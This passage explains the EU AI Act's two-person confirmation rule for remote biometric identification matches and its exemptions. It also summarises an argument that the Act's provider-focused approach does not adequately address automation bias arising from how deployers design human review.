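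The EU AI Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to search a crowd for a wanted person. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is like rejecting a part only when the classifier and two inspectors all reject it, so it reduces false accusations but increases the number of wanted people who go unnoticed. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

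Awareness of automation bias may do little to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn a hospital or an airport about over-reliance, but the hospital or airport decides how many items each person reviews, how quickly, and whether they see the classifier's result first.
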